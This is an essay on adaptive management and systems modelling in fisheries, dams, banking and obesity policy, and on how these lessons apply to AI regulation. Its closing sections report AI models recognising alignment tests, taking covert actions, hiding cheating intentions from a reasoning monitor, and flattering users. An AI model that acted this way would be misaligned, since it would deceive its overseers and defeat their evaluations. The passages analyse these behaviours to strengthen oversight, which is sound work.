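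Nordhaus also argued that population growth in the model rose with living standards, while in real countries it fell. Forrester replied that Nordhaus had isolated one relationship that others in the model counteracted. Forrester also thought that people usually have enough data but fail to work out its consequences. He argued that everyone who passes a law relies on some model, even if it exists only in their head. This is a good reason to write assumptions down, but a computer will work out the consequences of false assumptions as accurately as those of true ones. In *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, Allen (1975) concluded that Forrester and Meadows had overstated what the model could do for policy.

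In *Debate sobre el crecimiento*, Nordhaus says the team's real contribution was to make explicit and quantitative what people had grasped only as an impression. Critics could attack Forrester's population equation because he had published it.

The book greatly influenced public debate, though governments didn't adopt its call to end growth. Nordhaus (1992) attributes its eager audience to worries about population and pollution, and after 1973 to rising oil prices and slower economic growth. But oil prices rose that year because of an embargo and production cuts, so the increase did not test the model.

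Later researchers compared the scenarios in *The Limits to Growth* with data. In 2008 Graham Turner found that the years from 1970 to 2000 resembled the scenario in which past trends continue. In 2021 Gaya Herrington found the closest match with two others, one that ends in collapse and one in which rapid technical progress prevents it. The scenarios had barely diverged by then, so the data couldn't show which was right. The match is evidence against dismissing the model as nonsense, but it is weak evidence for a collapse, because many theories would have predicted several decades of growth.

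### Cybersyn and the obesity map

Chile's socialist government, elected in 1970, nationalised many factories and needed a way to coordinate them. It hired Stafford Beer, whose cybernetic theory of organisations was meant to keep most decisions local. Under his Cybersyn project, factories sent production figures to Santiago by telex, a network of teleprinters. Software checked the figures for unusual changes and alerted managers, then passed the alert upwards if they didn't solve the problem in time. The team also built a futuristic control room and began work on a simulation of the economy.

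In October 1972 a strike by truck owners threatened food and fuel supplies. Officials used the telex network to find out where goods were short and which roads were open, and to direct the trucks that were still running. This helped the government survive the strike. The simulation never guided economic policy, and the control room remained a prototype. A military coup ended the project in September 1973.

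Cybersyn is good evidence that fast communication helps in an emergency, but it provides almost no evidence about whether cybernetics can run an economy, because the coup came before anyone could find out.

Britain's obesity map, by contrast, survived but was difficult to use. In 2007 Foresight, a government programme that studies long-term issues, published a diagram of 108 factors that affect body weight, from genes to food advertising, with about 300 arrows between them. It was a useful corrective to the idea that obesity is just a failure of willpower. But most of the arrows had no equations behind them, so an official with money for one measure couldn't use the map to calculate which would help most. Foresight's well-known forecast that most British adults could be obese by 2050 came from a separate projection of past trends.

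The government responded in 2008 with a strategy that covered schools, food, exercise and health services. Dolly Theis and Martin White later counted 689 policies in the 14 obesity strategies that English governments published between 1992 and 2020, and found that many lacked the detail officials needed to carry them out. The map didn't cause this problem, since several of the strategies came before it, but the problem continued after the map appeared.

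A simple tax had one of the clearer effects in obesity policy. Petticrew's study recounts the industry's argument that obesity was too complex a problem for a tax on sugary drinks, but Britain introduced one in 2018. Manufacturers cut the average sugar content of the affected drinks by more than 40% between 2015 and 2019. This doesn't prove that the tax reduced obesity much.

### Ecology for banks

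Supporters claim their strongest success in banking. In February 2008, seven months before Lehman Brothers failed, the ecologists Robert May, Simon Levin and George Sugihara published "Ecology for Bankers" in *Nature*. They suggested that bank regulators, like fisheries managers, should look beyond individuals to the system that connects them. They cited a study of American payments in which 66 banks out of thousands handled 75% of the money transferred in a day.

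Andrew Haldane, a senior official at the Bank of England, and May developed the idea in a 2011 paper in *Nature*. Regulators had mostly considered how likely each bank was to fail. Haldane and May wanted them to also consider how much damage its failure would do to others, and to make the most dangerous banks hold more capital, which absorbs losses. They compared such banks to people who infect many others in an epidemic. The physicist Neil Johnson warned in the same issue that making policy by analogy is risky.

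International regulators adopted such a rule. In November 2011 they named 29 banks whose failure could harm the world's financial system, and from 2016 they phased in extra capital requirements for banks on the list. They score each bank on its size, links to other institutions, complexity, activity across borders and how hard it would be to replace.

Ecology probably strengthened the case for this rule but didn't create it. Governments had called for tougher standards for such institutions in 2009, after rescuing several of them, and economists had modelled contagion between banks without help from ecologists.

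Later studies found that reducing connections between banks helps only against some shocks. Suppose a bank fails and its lenders, each with £3 billion of capital, lose £20 billion between them. If there are four lenders, each loses £5 billion and all four fail. If there are ten, each loses £2 billion and all survive. But if the total loss is £40 billion, the ten lose £4 billion each and all of them fail. In 2015 Daron Acemoglu and colleagues proved more generally that dense connections protect banks against small shocks but spread large ones.

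In the same year, Paul Glasserman and Peyton Young found that losses on loans between banks are unlikely to cause widespread failures by themselves. Panic and forced asset sales matter more. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day, although the bank wasn't on the international list. Credit Suisse was on the list and met its capital requirements, but still needed an emergency takeover that month.

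Despite these limits, the "ecosystem" metaphor succeeded in banking because regulators could translate it into loans, losses and capital, and could order banks to report them. A similar rule for AI would need comparable figures, such as how many hospitals depend on one model and how long they could work without it.

### Data, models and words

These cases didn't all go wrong for the same reason. Data on how manufacturers respond to higher prices could have corrected the chromium forecast, but Forrester needed a different model for *Urban Dynamics*, because even perfect data on a city would leave out its suburbs.

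Sometimes the word "system" itself misleads people. Hoos complained that people used it for everything from weapons delivery to human anatomy, then assumed the same tools would work on all of them. Officials can check for this by asking whether any new measurement would change the advice they receive. If none would, the advice is probably based on the word alone.

Famous cases are also a biased sample. Suppose 100 of 1,000 systems studies fail, and half the failures become famous but only 2% of the successes do. People will then remember 50 failures and 18 successes, and may conclude that about three-quarters of such studies fail when the true figure is one in ten. Failures can also be undercounted, since the California agencies hid their disappointing reports.

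A less famous case went well. European governments that negotiated cuts in sulphur pollution in 1994 used RAINS, a computer model from an institute for systems analysis near Vienna. It estimated how much acid from each country fell on the others and where cuts would protect the most forests and lakes for the money. The negotiators had agreed on the harm and could measure it, while California's engineers could not do the same with crime.

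### "Systemic risk" in the EU AI Act

The European Union has put "systemic risk", a term from this tradition, into law. In finance, the term usually means the danger that trouble in one place will spread until the whole system stops working. The AI Act uses it for a risk that comes from the most capable general-purpose AI models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, which includes the companies that build products on a model.

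In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt and colleagues object that this approach largely ignores how risks in connected systems cascade and how unpredictable they are. The objection is too strong, because they quote only the part of the definition about actual or foreseeable harm. The full definition also mentions spread, and a model's reach can satisfy it without any foreseeable harm.

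It is still partly valid. The definition covers effects that spread from a single model, so it fits a defect that one model passes to thousands of products. It fits poorly if the danger comes from several companies' models reacting to one another, as when pricing agents learn to keep fares high.

The Act's method of selecting models has the same weakness. It presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. The European Commission can also designate a model for other reasons, including its number of users, but it designates models one at a time. Computing power is easy to count but is a poor measure of connections, which are part of every large bank's score.

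A company whose model qualifies must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Under the Act's timetable, these duties began to apply on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market when the duties began.

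A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes how companies can comply. It lists four risks that they must always assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over a model. To assess the last risk, developers must consider what goals a model might pursue against their wishes. A company can therefore meet much of its duty on "systemic" risk by studying one model closely.

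## How adaptive management has fared, and whether AI oversight can use it

The European Commission can change the AI Act's computing threshold without a new law. Kolt and colleagues want more AI rules to be this flexible, and they take the idea partly from adaptive management, a method that ecologists developed in the 1970s for fisheries and forests. Officials who use it treat a policy as an experiment, monitor the results and revise the policy. Unlike Forrester, they don't need a correct model of the whole system to begin, but they do need to learn from what happens, and in most attempts they have failed to do so.

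### How the method works

Holling (1978), in *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management*, offered the method as an alternative to fixed assessments of a project's possible effects. IIASA's *Expect the Unexpected* (1979), a summary by the institute near Vienna that later built the pollution model RAINS, gives a timetable for a large project:

1. In January, a manager appoints a core group of about four people, some of whom can build computer models, and about 15 specialists.
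2. In February, they meet officials and people with opposing interests, agree on what the problem is and sketch a model.
3. In April, they use the model to compare policies and see which missing facts matter most. The specialists spend the next five months looking for those facts.
4. In September, they correct the model and compare the policies again, with a senior official present.
5. By the end of the year, officials have a report on the options. Once they choose a policy, the group monitors its effects and meets again to suggest changes.

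The fisheries scientist Carl Walters (1986) then worked out how officials should choose their experiments. IIASA's *Adaptive Management of Renewable Resources* (1986), an overview of Walters's book of the same name, distinguishes two ways of learning. In passive adaptation, officials act on the model they think best until evidence contradicts it. In active adaptation, they may try a policy because its results will show which of several models is right.

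### A trial harvest

Walters's example was the sockeye salmon of the Fraser River in British Columbia, whose offspring return four years after the parents spawn. Two different curves relating the number of spawning fish to the number of offspring that return fit the records from 1939 to 1973. The curves differed only at spawning numbers that nobody had recorded, where one predicted much larger returns.

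Suppose, using simplified numbers, that the fishery leaves 1 million fish to spawn, 4 million offspring return, and boats catch 3 million of them. Either the river is full and more spawners wouldn't produce more offspring, or it has room and they would.

| Fish left to spawn | Return if the river is full | Return if it has room | Lasting catch if full | Lasting catch if it has room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
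| 1 million | 4 million | 4 million | 3 million | 3 million |
| 2 million | 4 million | 7 million | 2 million | 5 million |

Suppose officials think there is a 25% chance that the river has room. If they permanently left 2 million fish to spawn, they could expect an average catch of

$$0.75 \times 2 + 0.25 \times 5 = 2.75 \text{ million}$$

which is less than they catch now. A passive manager therefore continues to leave 1 million. But both ideas predict the same return from 1 million spawners, so this manager could count fish for a century without learning which is right.

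As a trial, an active manager leaves 2 million fish to spawn in one generation. The manager gives up 1 million fish, but has a one in four chance of learning how to catch 2 million more in every later generation. The expected gain is half a million fish per generation, so a trial with a clear result makes up for the loss, on average, after two generations.

Real results are less clear because returns also depend on conditions at sea. Suppose that returns vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 million, and 6.5 million fish come back. This is about four times as likely if the river has room. The odds that it has room were 1 to 3, and the new odds are

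$$\frac{1}{3} \times 4 = \frac{4}{3}$$

which is a probability of about 57%. The expected catch from leaving 2 million fish is now about 3.7 million, so the revised policy is to keep leaving 2 million and keep counting. If only 4 million fish had come back, the probability would have fallen to about 4%, and the manager would have returned to the old policy.

The manager would have learned almost nothing from a smaller trial. If 1.1 million fish were left, the returns predicted by the two ideas would differ by only about 0.3 million, and it would take around 100 returns to distinguish that difference from ordinary variation. Walters's calculations likewise suggested that making a small change is worse than making either a large one or no deliberate change. But very large changes can destroy the stock, so there is also an upper limit on the size of a useful experiment.

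In the real dispute, Walters and a colleague recommended less fishing across the whole river. Walters (1997), in *Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems*, recalls that government biologists wanted to test the idea on one or a few spawning sites instead. Walters objected that a small test couldn't show whether extra fish would recolonise abandoned sites. Pink salmon in the same river had grown from a few thousand in one upstream tributary in the early 1950s to several million by the late 1980s. Crawley and Tanaka's warning about testing only 16 AI agents is similar, since a small trial can miss effects that appear only at a large scale.

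### How often officials have tried it

By 1997 Walters had taken part in 25 planning exercises for rivers and coasts. Seven led to large experiments, and only two of those were well designed, with enough controls and repetition. Walters (2007), in *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?*, counted more than 100 attempts, most of which failed in the sense that nobody carried out the experiment. His judgment is more credible because he helped invent the method and had every reason to want it to succeed.

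*Adaptive management of biological systems* (Westgate and colleagues, 2013) found 1,336 articles in the scientific literature, of which only 61 explicitly claimed to put the method into practice. These described 54 projects, 13 of which had published monitoring data. Some of the others may have learned something without publishing it, so the 13 may not include every success. But even those 13 varied enormously in whether they kept monitoring or compared alternative policies.

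Claims of success need similar caution. Rist and colleagues' *Adaptive Management: Where Are We Now?* found that more than half of the studies that applied the method claimed it had worked, but none measured its benefits or costs against an alternative.

These reviews show that adaptive management is hard to carry out. They provide much less evidence about how well it works, because so few officials have carried it out.

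### Ducks and a dam

Adaptive management has had its main success in American duck hunting, where the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service adopted it in 1995 to set hunting seasons. Biologists disagreed about whether hunters mostly shoot ducks that would have died that year anyway, and about how much crowding reduces breeding. The agency combined the possible answers into four models of the mallard population and gave each model a weight. Every year it compares each model's prediction of the number of mallards with a count by survey crews, and gives more weight to the models that predicted best. It then uses the weighted models to choose a restrictive, moderate or liberal season.

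The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service has also corrected the models themselves. For the 2002 season, it adjusted its estimates of mallard population growth, which had been too high by 11% in the middle of the continent and 16% in the east. The programme is still running, as the agency's *Adaptive Harvest Management 2026 Hunting Season* shows.

According to Split Reed's *Mallard Population Estimate Hits 33-Year Low* (2026), mallards are scarcer than at any time in 33 years, although the total number of ducks is close to its long-term average. Scientists quoted by the conservation group Ducks Unlimited attribute the changes mainly to drought and lost wetlands, and current hunting is still sustainable according to the models. Both conclusions may be right, but the agency has chosen liberal seasons almost every year since 1997, so it has little recent evidence of what happens to mallards when hunters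 shoot fewer of them. By Walters's standard, this is closer to passive adaptation than to an experiment.

Glen Canyon Dam, on the Colorado River upstream of the Grand Canyon, is a more mixed case. The dam made the river cold and clear and ended the floods that had built up sandbars. Since the 1990s, officials have varied its water releases to help the sandbars and the humpback chub, an endangered fish, while also protecting a trout fishery and electricity production.

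*Surprise and Opportunity for Learning in Grand Canyon* (Melis, Walters and Korman, 2015) reports that only about half of the government's 1995 predictions came true and that none of the large experiments had led to an unambiguous recommendation. For example, chub did better after 2003, but drought had warmed the river and there were also fewer trout near the chub's spawning area. Chub hadn't thrived in the early 1990s, when trout were scarce but the water was cold, so warmth probably helped. But nobody had observed warm water with many trout, so it was unclear whether warmth alone would be enough.

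Melis and colleagues regard such surprises as scientific successes. That is reasonable for a research programme, but an official who has to set next month's releases needs more. Critics also complained that the programme lacked measurable targets and rarely led to lasting policy changes.

A more recent experiment had a narrower aim. The Bureau of Reclamation (2025), which runs the dam, reports that releases of cooler water in 2024 stopped smallmouth bass, a recently arrived predator, from producing a new generation. The releases reduced the dam's electricity output, but officials could see within a year whether they had worked. In 2026 the Bureau reported strong chub populations.

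### Why attempts fail

Walters traces most failures to a lack of money for monitoring, decision-makers who won't admit uncertainty, and a lack of people willing to do the hard work of running an experiment. In seven of the 25 planning exercises, people kept gathering data and refining computer models instead of trying a policy. Scientists and officials also protected their existing programmes. Even environmentalists disagreed, because some endangered species had prospered under the old management and restoration might harm them.

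Good monitoring doesn't help if officials can't act on it. Lake trout populations in the Great Lakes can collapse suddenly because sea lampreys, which are parasites, can still find the trout after fishing has made them scarce. IIASA's overview describes a policy of letting catches rise until a collapse begins and then cutting them quickly. This could produce more fish on average than a permanently low catch, and existing surveys could detect a collapse in time. But a large tourist industry depended on the trout, so officials might have needed years of debate before they could cut the catch.

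A legal duty to adapt doesn't solve these problems either. California's law on marine reserves required an adaptive approach, and many people helped choose the sites. Yet in *New Paper Shows Participatory Adaptive Management Leads to Environmental Learning Outcomes*, Walters complains of little commitment to the monitoring needed to tell which reserves were doing any good.

### What American courts have demanded

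American agencies often promise adaptive management when they approve a project whose effects they can't predict. In *Adaptive Management in the Courts*, Ruhl and Fischman (2011) called the diluted version many of them practise "a/m-lite". In *Judging Adaptive Management Practices of U.S. Agencies*, Fischman and Ruhl (2016) analysed the federal court opinions on adaptive management published up to the start of 2015. The plans that judges criticised typically lacked clear objectives, thresholds for the monitoring results, or a defined action to take when results crossed a threshold.

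In a dispute over water pumping in California, the government's plan for the delta smelt, a small threatened fish, set out warning signs that would lead a group of experts to meet and consider recommendations. A federal judge rejected the plan in 2007, partly because it didn't require anyone to protect the fish once the signs appeared.

Courts can't make agencies practise adaptive management well, because American law gives agencies considerable discretion. Fischman and Ruhl also see a lasting conflict between the flexibility the method needs and the transparency, public participation and final decisions that the law requires. Judge and Elahi, in *Regulation fit-for-complexity*, add that laws depend on predictability and proof of causes, which complex systems often don't provide. Glicksman (2022) is more hopeful and argues that agencies can reconcile the method with environmental review if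 they pay careful attention to legal requirements.

Lawmakers can reduce the conflict by fixing the procedure for changing a rule, but not the rule itself. For example, a law could state that if more than five in every 10,000 chatbot refunds are fraudulent, a clerk must approve all refunds for the next three months. Shops would know exactly what would change the rule, even if they couldn't know in advance which rule would apply in March.

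### Whether AI rules say when they will change

Gregory, Ohlson and Arvai, in *Deconstructing Adaptive Management*, propose that managers consider a problem's scale, the kinds of uncertainty, the costs and benefits, and the support of institutions before they choose the method. Together with the cases above, this suggests five conditions for success:

- The overseers have a clear aim.
- They can observe the results.
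- They can reverse a step that goes wrong.
- They have time to learn before the system changes.
- Somebody has the authority to change course.

Kolt and colleagues say that AI rules don't specify what should prompt a revision, which is slightly unfair to one of their examples, the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. The Act lists factors the Commission must consider, including documented reports of harm. But it doesn't specify how many reports are enough, so it has the same weakness that judges found in the agencies' plans.

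| Rule | Who can revise it | What prompts a revision |
|---|---|---|
| Risk framework of the US standards institute NIST | NIST, after regular reviews with public comment | Not specified |
| China's interim measures on generative AI (2023) | The government, which may replace them with a broader law | Not specified |
| The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses | The European Commission, which reviews it every year | Listed factors, without thresholds |
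| Company safety frameworks under California's 2025 law on frontier AI | The company, which must review its framework every year and publish reasons for important changes | Mostly the company's judgement |

Companies' own frameworks are more specific in that they typically name a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and describe the safeguards a model needs once it has that ability. In May 2025 Anthropic's tests couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 had such an ability, so the company applied the stricter safeguards defined in its framework.

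But the company also sets the threshold, runs the test and can rewrite the framework. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. A company may have commercial reasons for doing so, but a rival's lack of safeguards isn't evidence that they are unnecessary. Under adaptive management, a policy should change in response to results, and an outside body could check that it did.

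### What overseers can observe and reverse

AI developers have an advantage that any fisheries scientist would envy. There is one Fraser River, but a developer can run a million identical copies of a model and give half of them a new safeguard. Suppose that each half performs a million tasks, and that there are 100 unwanted submissions to outside websites without the safeguard and 60 with it. Chance would typically produce a difference of about

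$$\sqrt{100 + 60} \approx 13$$

so a difference of 40 is good evidence that the safeguard works. The developer could have this result in days.

The method is much weaker for rare disasters. If 10,000 trials produce none, the true rate could still be about 3 in 10,000. A company whose agents perform a million such tasks a day could then expect up to 300 disasters daily. For irreversible harms, overseers have to rely on the argument for early action instead.

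Whether a step is reversible depends on how developers release a model. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users, and withdrew it within days. The company's automated tests and its trial with a small group of users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt something was off. This was adaptive management with poorly chosen measurements, and it caused limited harm because OpenAI could still restore the previous version. A developer that publishes a model's parameters can't withdraw them, because other people already have copies.

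Even a reversible decision can be hard to reverse once people depend on it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, users complained so strongly that the company restored it for paying customers within days. An overseer who ordered a popular model off the market might face the same resistance as officials who wanted to cut the trout catch. Stating the conditions for withdrawal would be easier before people come to rely on the model.

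### Time and authority

Lee (1999), in *Appraising Adaptive Management*, places the method between laboratory experiments and trial and error, and warns that its lessons may come too late to predict or control events. This is a particular problem with AI. Salmon in 2030 will be much like salmon today, but a company may replace its model within months, and a safeguard that worked on the old model may fail on the new one.

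Regulators should therefore experiment mainly with things that change more slowly than models. For example, a regulator could randomly assign 40 companies to monthly or yearly inspections and compare how quickly they discover and report incidents. The result might remain useful through several generations of models. The two inspection schedules would also have to differ enough to produce a detectable effect. Changing from yearly inspections to one every 11 months would be too small a change, like leaving an extra 100,000 salmon.

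The European Commission can revise the lists and thresholds described above, while California's officials can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. The state can, however, fine companies that break the existing rules.

In December 2026, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* described three major proposals in Congress, none of which had become law. Each would create a federal regulator and let the government block dangerous models, which would supply some of the missing authority. Most measures in one proposal would begin only after 18 months, when the models lawmakers had in mind might already be obsolete. The regulator would need the power to update its tests without returning to Congress.

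### When the model recognises the experiment

Adaptive management assumes that even noisy results are informative. That assumption fails if a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, the problem Karnofsky described. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

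Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the tests that it doesn't recognise and never in those that it does. If it recognises 20% of the tests, its overseers observe misbehaviour in

$$0.8 \times 0.10 = 8\%$$

of all tests. Now suppose that retraining leaves the underlying tendency unchanged but teaches the model to recognise 80% of the tests. The overseers then observe 2% and conclude that the retraining removed three-quarters of the problem. If they relax other safeguards as a result, learning from experience has made them less safe.

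Something like this may have happened when Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* reports that the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often showed that they knew they were taking an alignment test, and the researchers found in further experiments that this awareness reduced covert actions. They therefore couldn't rule out that test awareness explained part of the improvement.

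Overseers could look only at the tests that a model shows no sign of recognising. In the example above, this would correctly give 10% both before and after retraining. But a model may recognise a test without writing that it has, and hard-to-recognise tests may differ from easy ones in other ways. Records of ordinary use also help, especially where misbehaviour leaves evidence, such as a payment or a submitted form. But they can't establish how a model would behave in a situation it hasn't met outside a test.

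### What pests can teach overseers

Defenders of adaptive management can reply that farmers and doctors have long dealt with pests and pathogens that adapt to treatment. Their method, resistance management, starts from the assumption that every treatment will put pressure on its target to change.

Some cotton and maize plants contain genes from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt) that make them poisonous to certain insects. American regulators required farmers to plant refuges of ordinary crops nearby, where insects without resistance could survive. Suppose ten resistant moths survive on the Bt crop and 1,000 ordinary moths come from the refuge. If they mate at random, only about 1% of the resistant moths' partners are also resistant. The other matings produce offspring with one copy of the resistance gene, and the Bt crop kills these offspring if an insect needs two copies to survive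 the poison. Without the refuge, the ten resistant moths could mate only with one another.

Efforts to manage insect resistance to Bt crops have had mixed results, but these are much better documented than the results of most adaptive management. Tabashnik, Fabrick and Carrière (2023) examined 73 combinations of an insect species, a country and a Bt poison. In 26 of them, resistance had made the crop less effective in the field. Another 17 showed early signs of resistance, and 30 showed no loss of susceptibility. The pink bollworm, a cotton pest, stayed susceptible in Arizona, where farmers planted large refuges, but became resistant in India, where many farmers didn't plant them.

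Developers can't copy the refuge, because AI models don't interbreed, but they can limit the pressure on a safeguard they want to keep. Baker and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used a second model to read the reasoning of a model that cheated on programming tasks. When they also penalised the model in training for reasoning that mentioned cheating, it learned to hide its intentions and often continued to cheat. It would have been better to keep some of the monitoring out of training and use it only to detect cheating, much as doctors hold certain antibiotics in reserve.

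Developers can also borrow the habit of checking whether a treatment still works. Scientists collect insects from fields and expose them to the poison in a laboratory, so they often detect resistance before farmers lose a crop. A developer could train some models to misbehave secretly, run the usual tests on them each year, and record what share the tests catch. If that share fell from 90% to 60%, the developer would know that passing the tests had become weaker evidence of good behavior, even if its newest model passed them all.

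Unlike resistant moths in a laboratory test, though, a deceptive model may hide how it would otherwise behave. The models trained to misbehave may also be easier to catch than one that learned to deceive by itself. Overseers can tighten a safeguard after a bad test result, since a model that misbehaves when it suspects a test is unlikely to behave better unobserved. Before loosening one, they should require evidence that would hold even if the model recognised the test, such as evidence that technical limits would contain it if it misbehaved.
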